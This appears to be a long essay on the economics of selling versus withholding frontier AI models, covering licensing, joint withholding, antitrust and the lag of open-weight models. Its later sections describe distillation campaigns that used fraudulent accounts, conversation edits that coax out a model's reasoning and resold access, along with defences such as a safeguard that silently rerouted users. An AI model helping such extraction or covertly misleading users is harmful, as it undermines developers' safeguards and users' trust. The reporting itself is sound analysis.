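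One such cost is the risk of distillation. In the example, selling adds 133 to the developer's yearly profit, but if the competitor learned to match the model for free, the developer's profit would fall from 844 to 400. If the copy affected the whole year, selling would lower expected profit if it raised the chance of copying by more than 30 percentage points. The true threshold is lower because a copy does damage in later years too. Copying does less damage, though, if competitors would have caught up anyway.

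Customers can also become competitors in AI itself. Abramovitch notes that Cursor, by serving other companies' models, can see which suggested code changes programmers prefer and train its own models on that information. Per-token pricing does not deal with this, because customers pay the same rate whatever they use the model for. A developer can forbid uses that help train rival models, as OpenAI's terms do, but it then has to detect violations.

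Pricing by the token also fails when a short answer is very valuable. In the licensing example, the royalty captures the whole saving because each unit of output involves one use of the invention. But a trading firm might spend a few dollars on tokens to analyse an earnings report and then bet a billion dollars on the result. A token price high enough to capture that gain would drive away people who use the model to draft emails. The developer could charge for results instead, but Narayanan and Kapur point out that it would have to measure them and that both sides would have reason to cheat. If it charged per resolved customer complaint, for instance, customers could put several complaints into one request. Trading results are easier to measure, but a firm would have to reveal its trades. The difficulty of charging for such answers is probably the best argument for using a model in-house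 where its answers are most valuable.

A shortage of computing power can also make keeping a model pay better. In the example, the royalty of 20 is worth having only if the chips that serve the competitor would otherwise earn less. If the developer could earn 25 by using those chips to train its next model, it would lose 5 on every unit it let the competitor make, and the competitor would not pay more than the 20 it saves. In one version of Hart and Tirole's model, a supplier with limited capacity merges with a customer and sends its scarce supplies to that customer, leaving others without. But Narayanan and Kapur expect the chip shortage to be temporary, which would make it a reason to ration access for some years rather than to end access. Leicht was less hopeful, since the best models keep getting more expensive to run.

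### What customers have that developers lack

All these calculations assume that the developer can run the customer's business as well as the customer does. Arrow doubted this for inventors in general, and johnswentworth doubted it for AI developers. A drug company has laboratories, experience with clinical trials and the trust of regulators. A bank has a licence and its customers' deposits. A model may one day supply much of the skill, but not the licence or a record of past dealings.

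Data is another obstacle. Narayanan and Kapur observe that much of the information AI companies would need is held in established business software, such as that of Salesforce and SAP, and that they mostly cannot access it. AI companies also lack the teams that older software companies spent decades placing inside their customers' organisations. A developer can get some of what it lacks by buying a company. Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio could help it discover drugs, and Abramovitch counts the purchase as a sign of the shift to in-house use. But one acquisition is weak evidence, and the essay's other signs include rumours that the AI company SSI is using its own models to trade.

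Buying a company also creates problems. Hart and Tirole listed several, including that managers have less reason to come up with good ideas when the new owner will collect the profits. An AI company that owned businesses in twenty industries would have to solve this problem in each of them.

A variation on the licensing example shows how much such limits matter. Suppose the strong model lowers the cost to 20, but the developer has the staff and customers to make only 10 units. If it keeps the model, it earns 550, while the competitor makes 15 units in the old way. A royalty of 40 per unit raises the developer's profit to 1,150, and a flat fee raises it to 1,350. Withholding, which tied for best when the developer could serve the whole market, now earns less than half as much as licensing. Colombo and colleagues found that, in general, a sufficiently constrained owner will license even a drastic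 invention.

A developer that is short of staff, licences or customer relationships can earn more by selling access to its model than by keeping it, because buyers bring their own. This doesn't apply to a developer short of chips, because serving API customers uses the developer's own chips.

New businesses also take time to become profitable, and a lead in AI may not last long enough. The shorter the lead, the more a developer has to concentrate in-house use on businesses that make money quickly. If open-source competitors catch up within 6 to 12 months, a developer could profit from trading in that time, since a trading desk can act on an advantage the same day, but it could not take a drug through clinical trials. Exclusive use of the best model might still help it find a better drug candidate, but competitors would have similar models long before the drug reached patients.

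Abramovitch argues that investors' pressure for profit will push developers towards in-house use, but the same pressure makes it hard to give up API revenue while new businesses are still losing money. Trading can bring in money quickly, but it is too small to support the whole industry. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years, they would need profits of at least $800 billion a year. Even if AI companies captured all $200 billion of net trading revenue and had no other costs, they would cover only a quarter of this. A single developer could still do very well from trading, but it would probably need other sources of income too.

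### Finished products as a middle course

Selling finished products gives a developer some of the advantages of in-house use. The developer controls the software through which people use the model, so it can charge for more than tokens and make copying harder. Customers keep their own staff, licences and data, so the developer does not need to enter every industry. Narayanan and Kapur think selling products is the developers' most likely route to lasting profit. They note that ChatGPT has long brought OpenAI more revenue than its API. Anthropic still depended mainly on API sales in early 2026, but Claude Code was growing very quickly.

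The most ambitious products are AI agents that companies would employ much like workers. Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first release from a major developer designed for this role. Such an agent could learn enough about how a company works to become very difficult to replace. The developer could then charge a price closer to a salary than to the cost of computing, and earn much of what it hoped to gain by running the business itself.

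A developer can take this course and still keep its API open, though it may have less reason to. Narayanan and Kapur report AI researcher Nathan Lambert's prediction that the leading companies will let their API businesses decay to protect more profitable products. The result would be much like the foreclosure of software companies that Big Technology described.

But competing with customers can drive them away even before a supplier treats them badly. Rey and Tirole use this to explain why AT&T separated from its equipment-making business in 1995. The regional telephone companies bought a lot of that equipment and were about to become AT&T's competitors. They had reason to fear that AT&T would favour itself, and might have turned to other manufacturers. AI customers can change suppliers more easily than telephone companies could, so a developer that competes with them risks losing API revenue.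 That risk is small only if no other model is good enough to replace the developer's.

### A hedge fund or a cloud provider?

Some hedge funds accept no money from outsiders. A trading strategy can absorb only so much capital before its own trades move prices against it, and once the owners can supply that much themselves, outside money would only reduce their share of the profits. They have even less reason to sell the strategy, since a buyer would compete for the same trades. They also don't need a customer's factories or reputation to use it.

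Cloud providers rent computers to companies that compete with them in other markets. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, often rent from large technology companies whose AI products compete with theirs. If a provider turned such customers away, it would lose the rent, and they could go to another provider. It also has little to gain from taking over all its customers' businesses, because it has no particular skill at most of what they do.

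An AI model can resemble either case, depending on its use. When used to trade on public news, it is similar to the hedge fund's strategy, and a developer might reasonably keep its best model for trading while selling a weaker one. For most other work, it is more like the cloud provider's computers, at least while several companies sell similar models. That would change if one developer were far ahead, because a competitor it refused to supply couldn't buy an equally good model elsewhere. The chip shortage could have the same effect if other developers had no spare capacity.

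## What happens when several developers face the same choice?

A developer gains little from keeping its best model in-house if a rival sells an equally good one to everyone. Competing developers will therefore keep withholding their best models only if each has reason to expect the others to do the same.

### Five projects and one market

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar asked whether the West should merge its attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They argued that competition pushes developers to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, and that a single project would lack this incentive. A commenter replied that five equally advanced projects might not sell their latest models either, because each would expect the others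 to undercut it.

The commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. A project must spend $10 million on needs such as misuse monitoring and API infrastructure before it can sell access. A sole seller takes in $100 million at monopoly prices and nets $90 million. If two or more projects sell, competition drives the price down to the cost of running the models, so each earns about nothing and loses its $10 million. Every project would most like to be the only seller, and would rather nobody sold than several did.

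But "nobody sells" is not a Nash equilibrium in this model. If four projects hold back, the fifth can net 90 by selling. Davidson and Hadshar made the same objection when they asked why one of the five wouldn't break ranks. The stable outcomes are those with exactly one seller, since the seller would give up 90 by stopping and any other project would lose 10 by also selling. There are five such outcomes, and the payoffs don't determine which project sells.

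If the projects must decide at the same time, they may all guess wrong. Game theorists describe this with a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the others indifferent between their options. Suppose each project sells with probability *q*. A project that sells earns the 100 only if the other four don't sell, which has probability (1 − *q*)⁴. It is indifferent when 100(1 − *q*)⁴ − 10 = 0, so *q* is about 0.44. Nobody sells about 5.6 per cent of the time, exactly one project sells about 22 per cent of the time, and customers can choose between two or more sellers the remaining 72 per cent of the time.

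Adding more projects would not change this result much. The chance that nobody sells is 1 per cent with two projects and approaches 10 per cent as the number grows. The set-up cost matters more. It would have to be about $57 million, more than half of what a sole seller takes in, for five projects to leave the market empty half the time. The commenter conceded that a rough version of the infrastructure might be cheap, and that the first seller would keep some customers even after others matched it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The commenter also could not think of real markets in which no company offers a service that one company could offer profitably.

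In the model, profits also disappear too quickly. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a benchmark with milder competition, in which firms choose how much to sell. Most of the change then comes as the market goes from one firm to a handful, but those few firms still make money. With linear demand and the commenter's figures, each of five sellers would earn about $11 million before the set-up cost, just enough to cover it. All five would therefore sell, whatever they expected the others to do.

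### Could developers hold back together?

The commenter added that the projects might all see that selling was not worth it and punish any project that tried. This is possible in principle because developers make the choice again with every new model, so the others could later punish a developer that sells now.

Let *w* be what a developer earns each year while everyone withholds, *d* what it earns in the year it breaks ranks, and *p* what it earns in each later year, once the others have responded by selling too. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar due next year. Holding back is worth *w*/(1 − δ) in total, and breaking ranks is worth *d* + δ*p*/(1 − δ). A developer will hold back if the first is at least as large, which means that

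δ ≥ (*d* − *w*)/(*d* − *p*).

In the commenter's model, *d* is 90 and *p* is 0. If withholding earns nothing, δ would have to be at least 1, so joint withholding fails however patient the developers are. If each developer earns 30 a year by using its model in-house, a δ of 0.67 is enough to sustain joint withholding. A company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year has a δ of 0.91, so it would withhold.

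That calculation assumes the arrangement could last indefinitely. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance each year that it ends anyway, for example because an outsider publishes a comparable model or one developer pulls far ahead. The effective δ then falls to about 0.55, and each developer would rather take the 90 now. The faster AI progresses, the less a developer can rely on future profits from cooperation.

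The required δ also rises with the number of developers. If in-house use is worth 150 a year in total and the developers share it equally, the required δ is 0.17 for two developers, 0.67 for five and 0.83 for ten.

It is hard to make a threat of punishment both believable and effective. In the commenter's model, a project that enters the market to punish a defector spends 10 and earns nothing, so it would do better to stay out and leave the defector with its 90. The threat is more believable if rivals can make money by selling, but then their entry hurts the defector less. If each developer could earn 40 a year when all of them sell, none would hold back for 30.

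UChicago News's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. If one firm can credibly commit to more caution, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Withholding for profit has the opposite effect in the five-project model, because a project gains most from selling when all the others withhold.

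The safety benefit of restricting access also depends on what rivals release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models one developer's choice between releasing a model to everyone and giving it to defenders first, which leaves attackers a generation behind. The benefit depends on the gap between defenders' and attackers' models, and hardly at all on how capable those models are overall. A rival that publicly released a comparable model would close that gap.

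### Detection and the law

Cartels often break down because members give secret discounts. Developers would quickly notice if one of them began selling its best model through a public API, but a private contract with a bank or a government would be harder to detect. A developer could also sell a model and claim to be keeping a better one in-house, which outsiders would struggle to check.

Independent evaluators could make it easier for developers to check whether their competitors are withholding models. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the development of their most capable models until safety research could catch up. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company with access similar to an employee's. They would be there to check safety,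 but their access would also let them see which models the company was withholding. If they reported this to competitors, even indirectly, they would remove one of the main obstacles to joint withholding.

An explicit agreement would probably be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors whose only purpose is to restrict output. If a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination might need a government waiver, but his proposal at least has a safety purpose. Developers who agreed to keep finished models off the market to benefit their own businesses would not have that defence.

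Even the proposal to slow down soon led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, according to KSL's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The users claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing Amodei's essay, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to each company slowing down on its own.

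Lawyers disagree about how far a safety purpose would protect the companies. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought antitrust economists would look first at whether output fell. The European Commission has already fined carmakers about a billion dollars for something similar. They had worked together on technology to clean up emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

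One developer's restrictions can also raise antitrust questions if its partners compete with one another. Project Glasswing, the consortium whose members had exclusive access to Mythos Preview, could itself breach the Sherman Act, according to an April ProMarket analysis cited in AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Companies also have less official guidance since the US authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

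Developers would be much harder to prosecute if each decided to withhold models without any agreement. But they would have to guess when to start, which models to withhold and what counted as defecting. Guessing is easier for two developers than for seven, and easier still if one of them has already withheld a model and the other can follow.

### Does the best choice depend on the lead?

The rule of thumb in Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology essay is that a developer should sell models when it has a long lead, withhold its best model when its lead is narrow, and sell products when it is nearly tied with others. Kantrowitz expects competition to lower what companies will pay for metered access, leaving most of the profit to whoever makes the best products or owns the computing power to run them.

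In the previous section's licensing example, however, selling to a competitor is most valuable at moderate leads, roughly where Kantrowitz recommends withholding. With the unit cost at 40, royalties from a competing customer add nothing to the developer's profit if the next-best model is equally good. They add 133 if the developer's model saves 10 more per unit than the next-best, 150 if it saves 15 more, and 133 if it saves 20 more. If it saves 30 more, the customer could not compete using the next-best model, so selling to it adds nothing.

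Kantrowitz could still be right if a brief head start in products wins customers who stay. Suppose that the developer's model saves 10 more than the next-best for a year, after which the rival catches up. Withholding the model costs the developer 133 in lost royalties that year. If the customers it wins bring in an extra 30 a year for the next five years, it gains 150, slightly more than it lost, before any discounting. Kantrowitz argues that established software companies are vulnerable to losing customers this way because they have old products and rigid organisations. But customers who can easily switch to a better product would not stay for five years, so the developer would give up the royalties for very little.

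His rule also overlooks the other leader, since he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic both had a narrow lead over the rest. If Anthropic withheld its best model and OpenAI did not, Anthropic's API customers could move to OpenAI, which would get their money and a reputation for reliability. The two companies would be in the same position as the players in the first section's table. A narrow lead is therefore a much weaker reason to withhold when two developers share it than when one holds it alone.

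A developer with a long lead can sell some models and withhold others. Davidson and Hadshar pointed out that it could sell weaker models at a high markup and use the strongest itself to extend its advantage over everyone else. This works only if the weaker models are still better than what rivals offer. A developer two generations ahead could sell last year's model and still offer the best one on the market, but a developer only three months ahead would soon be selling a model worse than its rivals'.

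### Why a trailing developer might publish its model

A developer that has fallen behind has less to protect by keeping its model closed. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each developer either publishes its model or keeps it closed. Publishing helps the developer, since outsiders fix bugs, suggest improvements and may want to work for it. It also helps rivals, who can build on what they learn. The race is winner-takes-all, so each developer cares only about how far it is ahead of or behind its best rival.

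A developer therefore publishes if doing so raises its own position more than its best rival's. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for three developers. Each row shows their positions after one of them publishes.

| Who publishes? | A | B | C | Effect on the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 90 | 60 | – |
| A | 105 | 98 | 90 | Its lead shrinks from 10 to 7 |
| B | 106 | 95 | 80 | It falls from 10 behind to 11 behind |
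| C | 101 | 92 | 65 | It moves from 40 behind to 36 behind |

Each developer gains 5 by publishing, but only C benefits overall, because A has little to learn from C's model, which is far behind its own. A and B therefore stay closed. If A published, C would improve by 30 points, but this does not affect A's decision, because B would still be its closest rival. If C improved by 40 points instead, it would overtake B and become A's closest rival. Mladenovic and colleagues note that such changes in rival make the game-theoretic model's predictions sensitive to the exact numbers.

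If developers can publish part of a model, such as its weights without its training data, there is provably always a stable outcome in which nobody needs to choose at random. If they must publish everything or nothing, it can be very hard to work out whether there is a stable outcome in which somebody publishes. The computation required may grow very quickly with the number of developers, but standard software can handle it when there are only a few.

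The model is theoretical and measures scientific progress rather than profit, but its prediction about trailing developers fits some known cases. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, observed that Meta, which was not first to market, released its models openly and tried to lead open-source AI. OpenAI is a less obvious case. In August 2025 it published open-weight models that *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes as close in ability to the best available. A leader may give up little by doing this if it keeps something better for itself.

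The model weakens the argument for dominance even if the leaders all want to withhold access. An agreement between them would not bind a developer that was too far behind to share in the profits and had much to gain from the attention and outside help that releasing its AI model would bring. Customers would then have at least that developer's AI model, so the leaders' advantage would be only as large as their lead over it.

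### One supplier or many?

Both kinds of joint restraint become easier as the number of developers falls, and forecasts of that number differ widely. Vipra and Korinek made an early forecast that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could serve it more cheaply than several. Training a model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs little, so the average cost falls as a developer gains customers. The same model can also serve many industries. Talent, data and computing power are scarce at the frontier but easier to obtain for developers that choose to stay behind it. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected one or a few suppliers of the best models and intense competition among the rest.

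The five-project market shows how rising costs might have this effect. Suppose that a sole seller would earn 100 before fixed costs, and that sellers compete in the gentler way described earlier. If each must spend 10 to stay in business, the market can support five. If the fixed cost rises to 30, it can support two, and at 50 only one. The number of sellers depends on the fixed cost relative to the available profit, so it would not fall if the market grew as fast as the cost of training.

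Data from users could strengthen the tendency. Vipra and Korinek thought in 2023 that this effect was fairly small. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a feedback loop in which use of an AI system produces data that improves it. If the loop is strong enough relative to how fast the data loses value, the market tips from competition to natural monopoly. The loop could make a leader more dominant, but it also gives the leader a reason to keep selling. A developer that served only itself would lose the data from everybody else's use to a rival that served the public.

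The opposite forecast is that competition will eliminate the profit from selling models. In one version, developers use AI to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. If they have similar chips and data, their systems may eventually find equally good ways to use those resources. Their models would then be interchangeable, and the price would fall to the cost of running them. A developer could still earn money from data that others lacked or from customers who disliked switching, but not from general intelligence itself. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* also predicts that supplying models will become more like a utility business, with lasting profits made elsewhere.

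Vipra and Korinek drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same possibility. They thought that models able to improve themselves would cause rapid and sustained progress, giving the leaders who invested most a durable advantage. The disagreement is over timing. Developers will converge only if improvements eventually run out or slow down enough for others to catch up. Even then, a developer that reaches that point several months early might earn a fortune before the others catch up.

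The evidence so far does not show a monopoly. Kantrowitz counts "five, six, or seven" developers near the top. He attributes this to open-weight models from China and to Google, Meta and SpaceX, which can spend heavily on AI without needing an immediate profit from it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US authorities consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Use of frontier models scored about 1,150, equivalent to a market with nearly nine equally large firms.

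This figure is less reassuring than it seems, because it measures how much people use each developer's models, not how good they are. A dozen suppliers may share the market while only one or two have the best model. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* still described a consensus that concentration in general-purpose AI was high, and noted that few companies could afford to train the largest models. The current number of developers also depends partly on investors and parent companies that tolerate losses. If they stopped doing so, fierce price competition could itself cause concentration, since developers that charged only enough to cover the cost of running their models could not pay to train the next ones.

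If AI models become interchangeable, a developer gives up little revenue by withholding its own, but its in-house businesses gain no advantage while other developers sell access to theirs. If one developer becomes a natural monopolist, it has no such rivals, so it can withhold its model whenever using it in-house earns more than selling access. Joint withholding is most plausible between these extremes, when two or three developers are well ahead of everyone else.

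Suppliers could also create that situation by deciding who gets chips. Akimitsu found far more concentration in the chip supply chain than among AI developers. Advanced chip packaging scored 8,100, and a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. He argues that the main danger is losing access to such an input, since even a large price rise would add little to the cost of the final product. A government that cut off most developers' supplies could leave the remaining few with much less competition, even if none of them had planned to withhold anything.

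## How long can restricted access hold?

A developer's exclusive use of a model ends as soon as outsiders get similar abilities. A rival can build an equally good model and sell it or publish its weights. Someone can train a copy on the model's answers or steal the model. An employee can take what they know to a competitor, and a customer can pass on access. A developer that withholds its model has no customers who could copy it or resell access, but it can't slow down a rival that makes its own discoveries.

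### How far behind are open-weight models?

Once someone publishes an open-weight model that matches a closed one, nobody can keep those abilities exclusive. The time the best open-weight models take to match closed ones is therefore a common measure of how quickly outsiders catch up.

The research organisation Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open-weight model can pass with a slightly lower score. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the lag grew to six months.

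In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

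*How far behind are open models*, a forum post, compared when closed and open-weight models first reached the same scores on 17 benchmarks, making about 110 comparisons in all. Open-weight models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions.

| Measured by | What it compares | Period or models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
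| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 (between 4 and 14) |
| AISI | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
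| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, 17 benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 (public), 8 to 10 (private) |

AISI found that open models' lag was shrinking on cyber tasks, but *How far behind are open models* found that their general lag had grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

### What the lags leave out

The difference between public and private benchmark results suggests that developers of open-weight models train on public test questions or tune their models to them. If so, public scores overstate how useful those models are. *How far behind are open models* speculated that the lag on real work is larger still, because the big closed developers have more business customers and learn from their feedback. Private tests may, however, understate what open-weight models can do, because testers who want to keep their questions private often run these models through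 outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform slightly worse.

Many jobs, though, don't require the strongest model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) judged GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A developer that withheld a stronger model would no longer have exclusive use of that ability. It would keep an advantage mainly in work that depends on beating somebody else's AI, such as trading.

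All these measures also cover only gaps that have already closed, while a developer deciding whether to withhold a new model wants to know how long the current gap will last. On the index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could say when an open-weight model would reach that score. AISI likewise warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

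Early evidence suggested that other developers would take a while to catch up with the leading US models. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading US models gained full control of the target in 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

Measuring how far open-weight models lag behind released models also understates how far they lag behind unreleased ones. Suppose a developer uses a model in-house for three months before release, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release. The measured lag is four months, but the developer was ahead of open-weight models for seven. If the developer never releases the model, the measured lag doesn't count it.

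Withholding models could also lengthen the lag. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht distinguished two kinds of "fast follower". One does all its own research and is a few months slower. The other needs access to the leaders' models because it imitates them and perhaps trains on their answers (distillation). If today's followers are mostly of the second kind, four months underestimates how long a developer could stay ahead by withholding. Whether it does depends largely on how much they rely on distillation.

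### Distillation

Distillation requires many answers from the stronger model, preferably with the reasoning behind them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

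By October, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies of secretly using Claude, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), from the U.S. agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies and called distillation the core of their AI strategy. These accusations come from the developer that says it was copied and from its government. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector.

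DeepSeek's R1 shows how hard it is to separate copying from independent progress. R1 matched the scores of OpenAI's o1-preview on several benchmarks 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used distillation to train R1, but outsiders can't tell how much longer DeepSeek would have taken without distillation.

A developer can forbid copying in its contracts. OpenAI's services agreement generally bans customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing ones, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. This term gives OpenAI grounds to close an account or sue, but it does little to stop somebody who signs up under a false name. It may also deter honest customers, such as a software company that wants to train a cheaper model and isn't sure whether OpenAI would consider it a competitor.

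Identity checks make false names harder to use. But the networks Anthropic describes use false identities and stolen payment methods, so checks strict enough to stop them would also delay or turn away many legitimate customers.

Monitoring seems to work better. Anthropic said on 12 October that new safeguards had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted by 90 to 99 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It put the false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a business sending a million legitimate requests a month would lose fewer than a thousand. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures. Anthropic expects a permanent contest with distillers and has not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past the new defences, CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar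 su inteligencia artificial* reported.

The defences also cost money. CNN Chile reported that Anthropic had turned away significant revenue, including payment for trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. Distillers often alter earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning, so Anthropic restricted such editing, and some customers had to update their software. Anthropic offered them a stopgap but warned that it could make Claude produce significantly more tokens, which customers pay for.

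Monitoring can also reduce customers' trust in a developer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it sent requests that triggered its distillation safeguard to an older model without telling the user, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). AI researchers objected, and within days Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard to release the model sooner, because a visible one takes longer to build when users can probe it for weaknesses.

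When one developer tightens its defences, distillers may move to another. The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic strengthened its protections, according to IBTimes UK. The report is unverified, but OpenAI said in September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked the core of it to people at Moonshot. If distillers can switch this easily, how much they can copy depends on the least protected of the leading developers.

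A developer may be able to protect particular abilities while selling the rest of the model. A White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 was weak at hacking. The Decoder suggested this was because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's public answers contained little to learn from. If so, any distillation did not transfer the most dangerous skills. Zhipu reportedly gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking skills and moved to an older Claude model.

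Selling only finished products makes copying harder, at the cost of API revenue, but does not stop it. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their programmers.

### Theft, departing staff and resale

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including those that filters hide from customers. Withholding a model from release does not protect it from theft, since it still has to run on a computer somewhere. A developer can keep the weights in a few well-guarded data centres and let only a few employees handle them, but that slows research and limits where the developer can find computing power. Leicht notes that many countries have not begun to think about securing their data centres, so a developer that worries about theft may refuse to run its best models there.

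Departing employees take mostly knowledge. An engineer who knows which of ten training methods worked can spare a new employer from trying the other nine. A developer can tell each team only what it needs to know, but its researchers will then waste time repeating one another's mistakes. Confidentiality agreements protect documents better than experience, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. To keep people, a developer can offer shares that they receive only after several years, though the best researchers will want a lot of them.

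Customers can pass their access on to others without copying the model. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of "transfer stations" that pass requests from Chinese companies to American models. A ban on resale backed by record-keeping, like Google's for Argon, creates work for customers, and some will not want a supplier to see what they use a model for.

### Forty partners

Each partner that a developer admits increases the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 40 partners has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the model in any month, independently of the others. The chance that none of them leaks it in a given month is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent. The chance of a leak is therefore about 33 per cent a month, and exclusivity lasts about three months on average (1 ÷ 0.33).

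In the last column of the table, a rival also catches up by itself after six months, if no leak has happened by then.

| Partners | Chance of a leak each month | Average months until a leak | Average months of exclusivity with a rival six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 10% | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| 40 | 33% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 87% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Cutting the number of partners from 40 to one would extend exclusivity from 3 months to 100 if there were no rival, but with the rival it only about doubles the period of exclusivity. A developer gains less from secrecy when the competition is closer, so it has more reason to admit partners and take their money.

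Choosing more reliable partners can help as much as having fewer. If each of the 40 partners had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the model each month, the first leak would come after about 25 months on average. But partners' risks are not independent. Many may use the same security software, for example, so one flaw could expose them all.

The example also assumes that every leak is permanent. Leaked weights can't be recalled, but partners normally use a model through the developer's servers, so they can leak only access or answers. The developer can then close the account. Anthropic says it has sometimes banned distillers' accounts in under two hours.

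A wide circle of partners may also attract the government's attention. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, cited a Wired report that the June directive against Fable and Mythos was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to a South Korean company. US officials alleged that the South Korean company had ties to China.

### Does better security encourage a race?

Some people argue that better security makes a race more attractive because it raises the prize for finishing first. If theft were impossible, the first developer to build a very powerful model could keep it and perhaps dominate everyone else, whereas nobody could make much money by building a model that anybody could steal as soon as it was finished.

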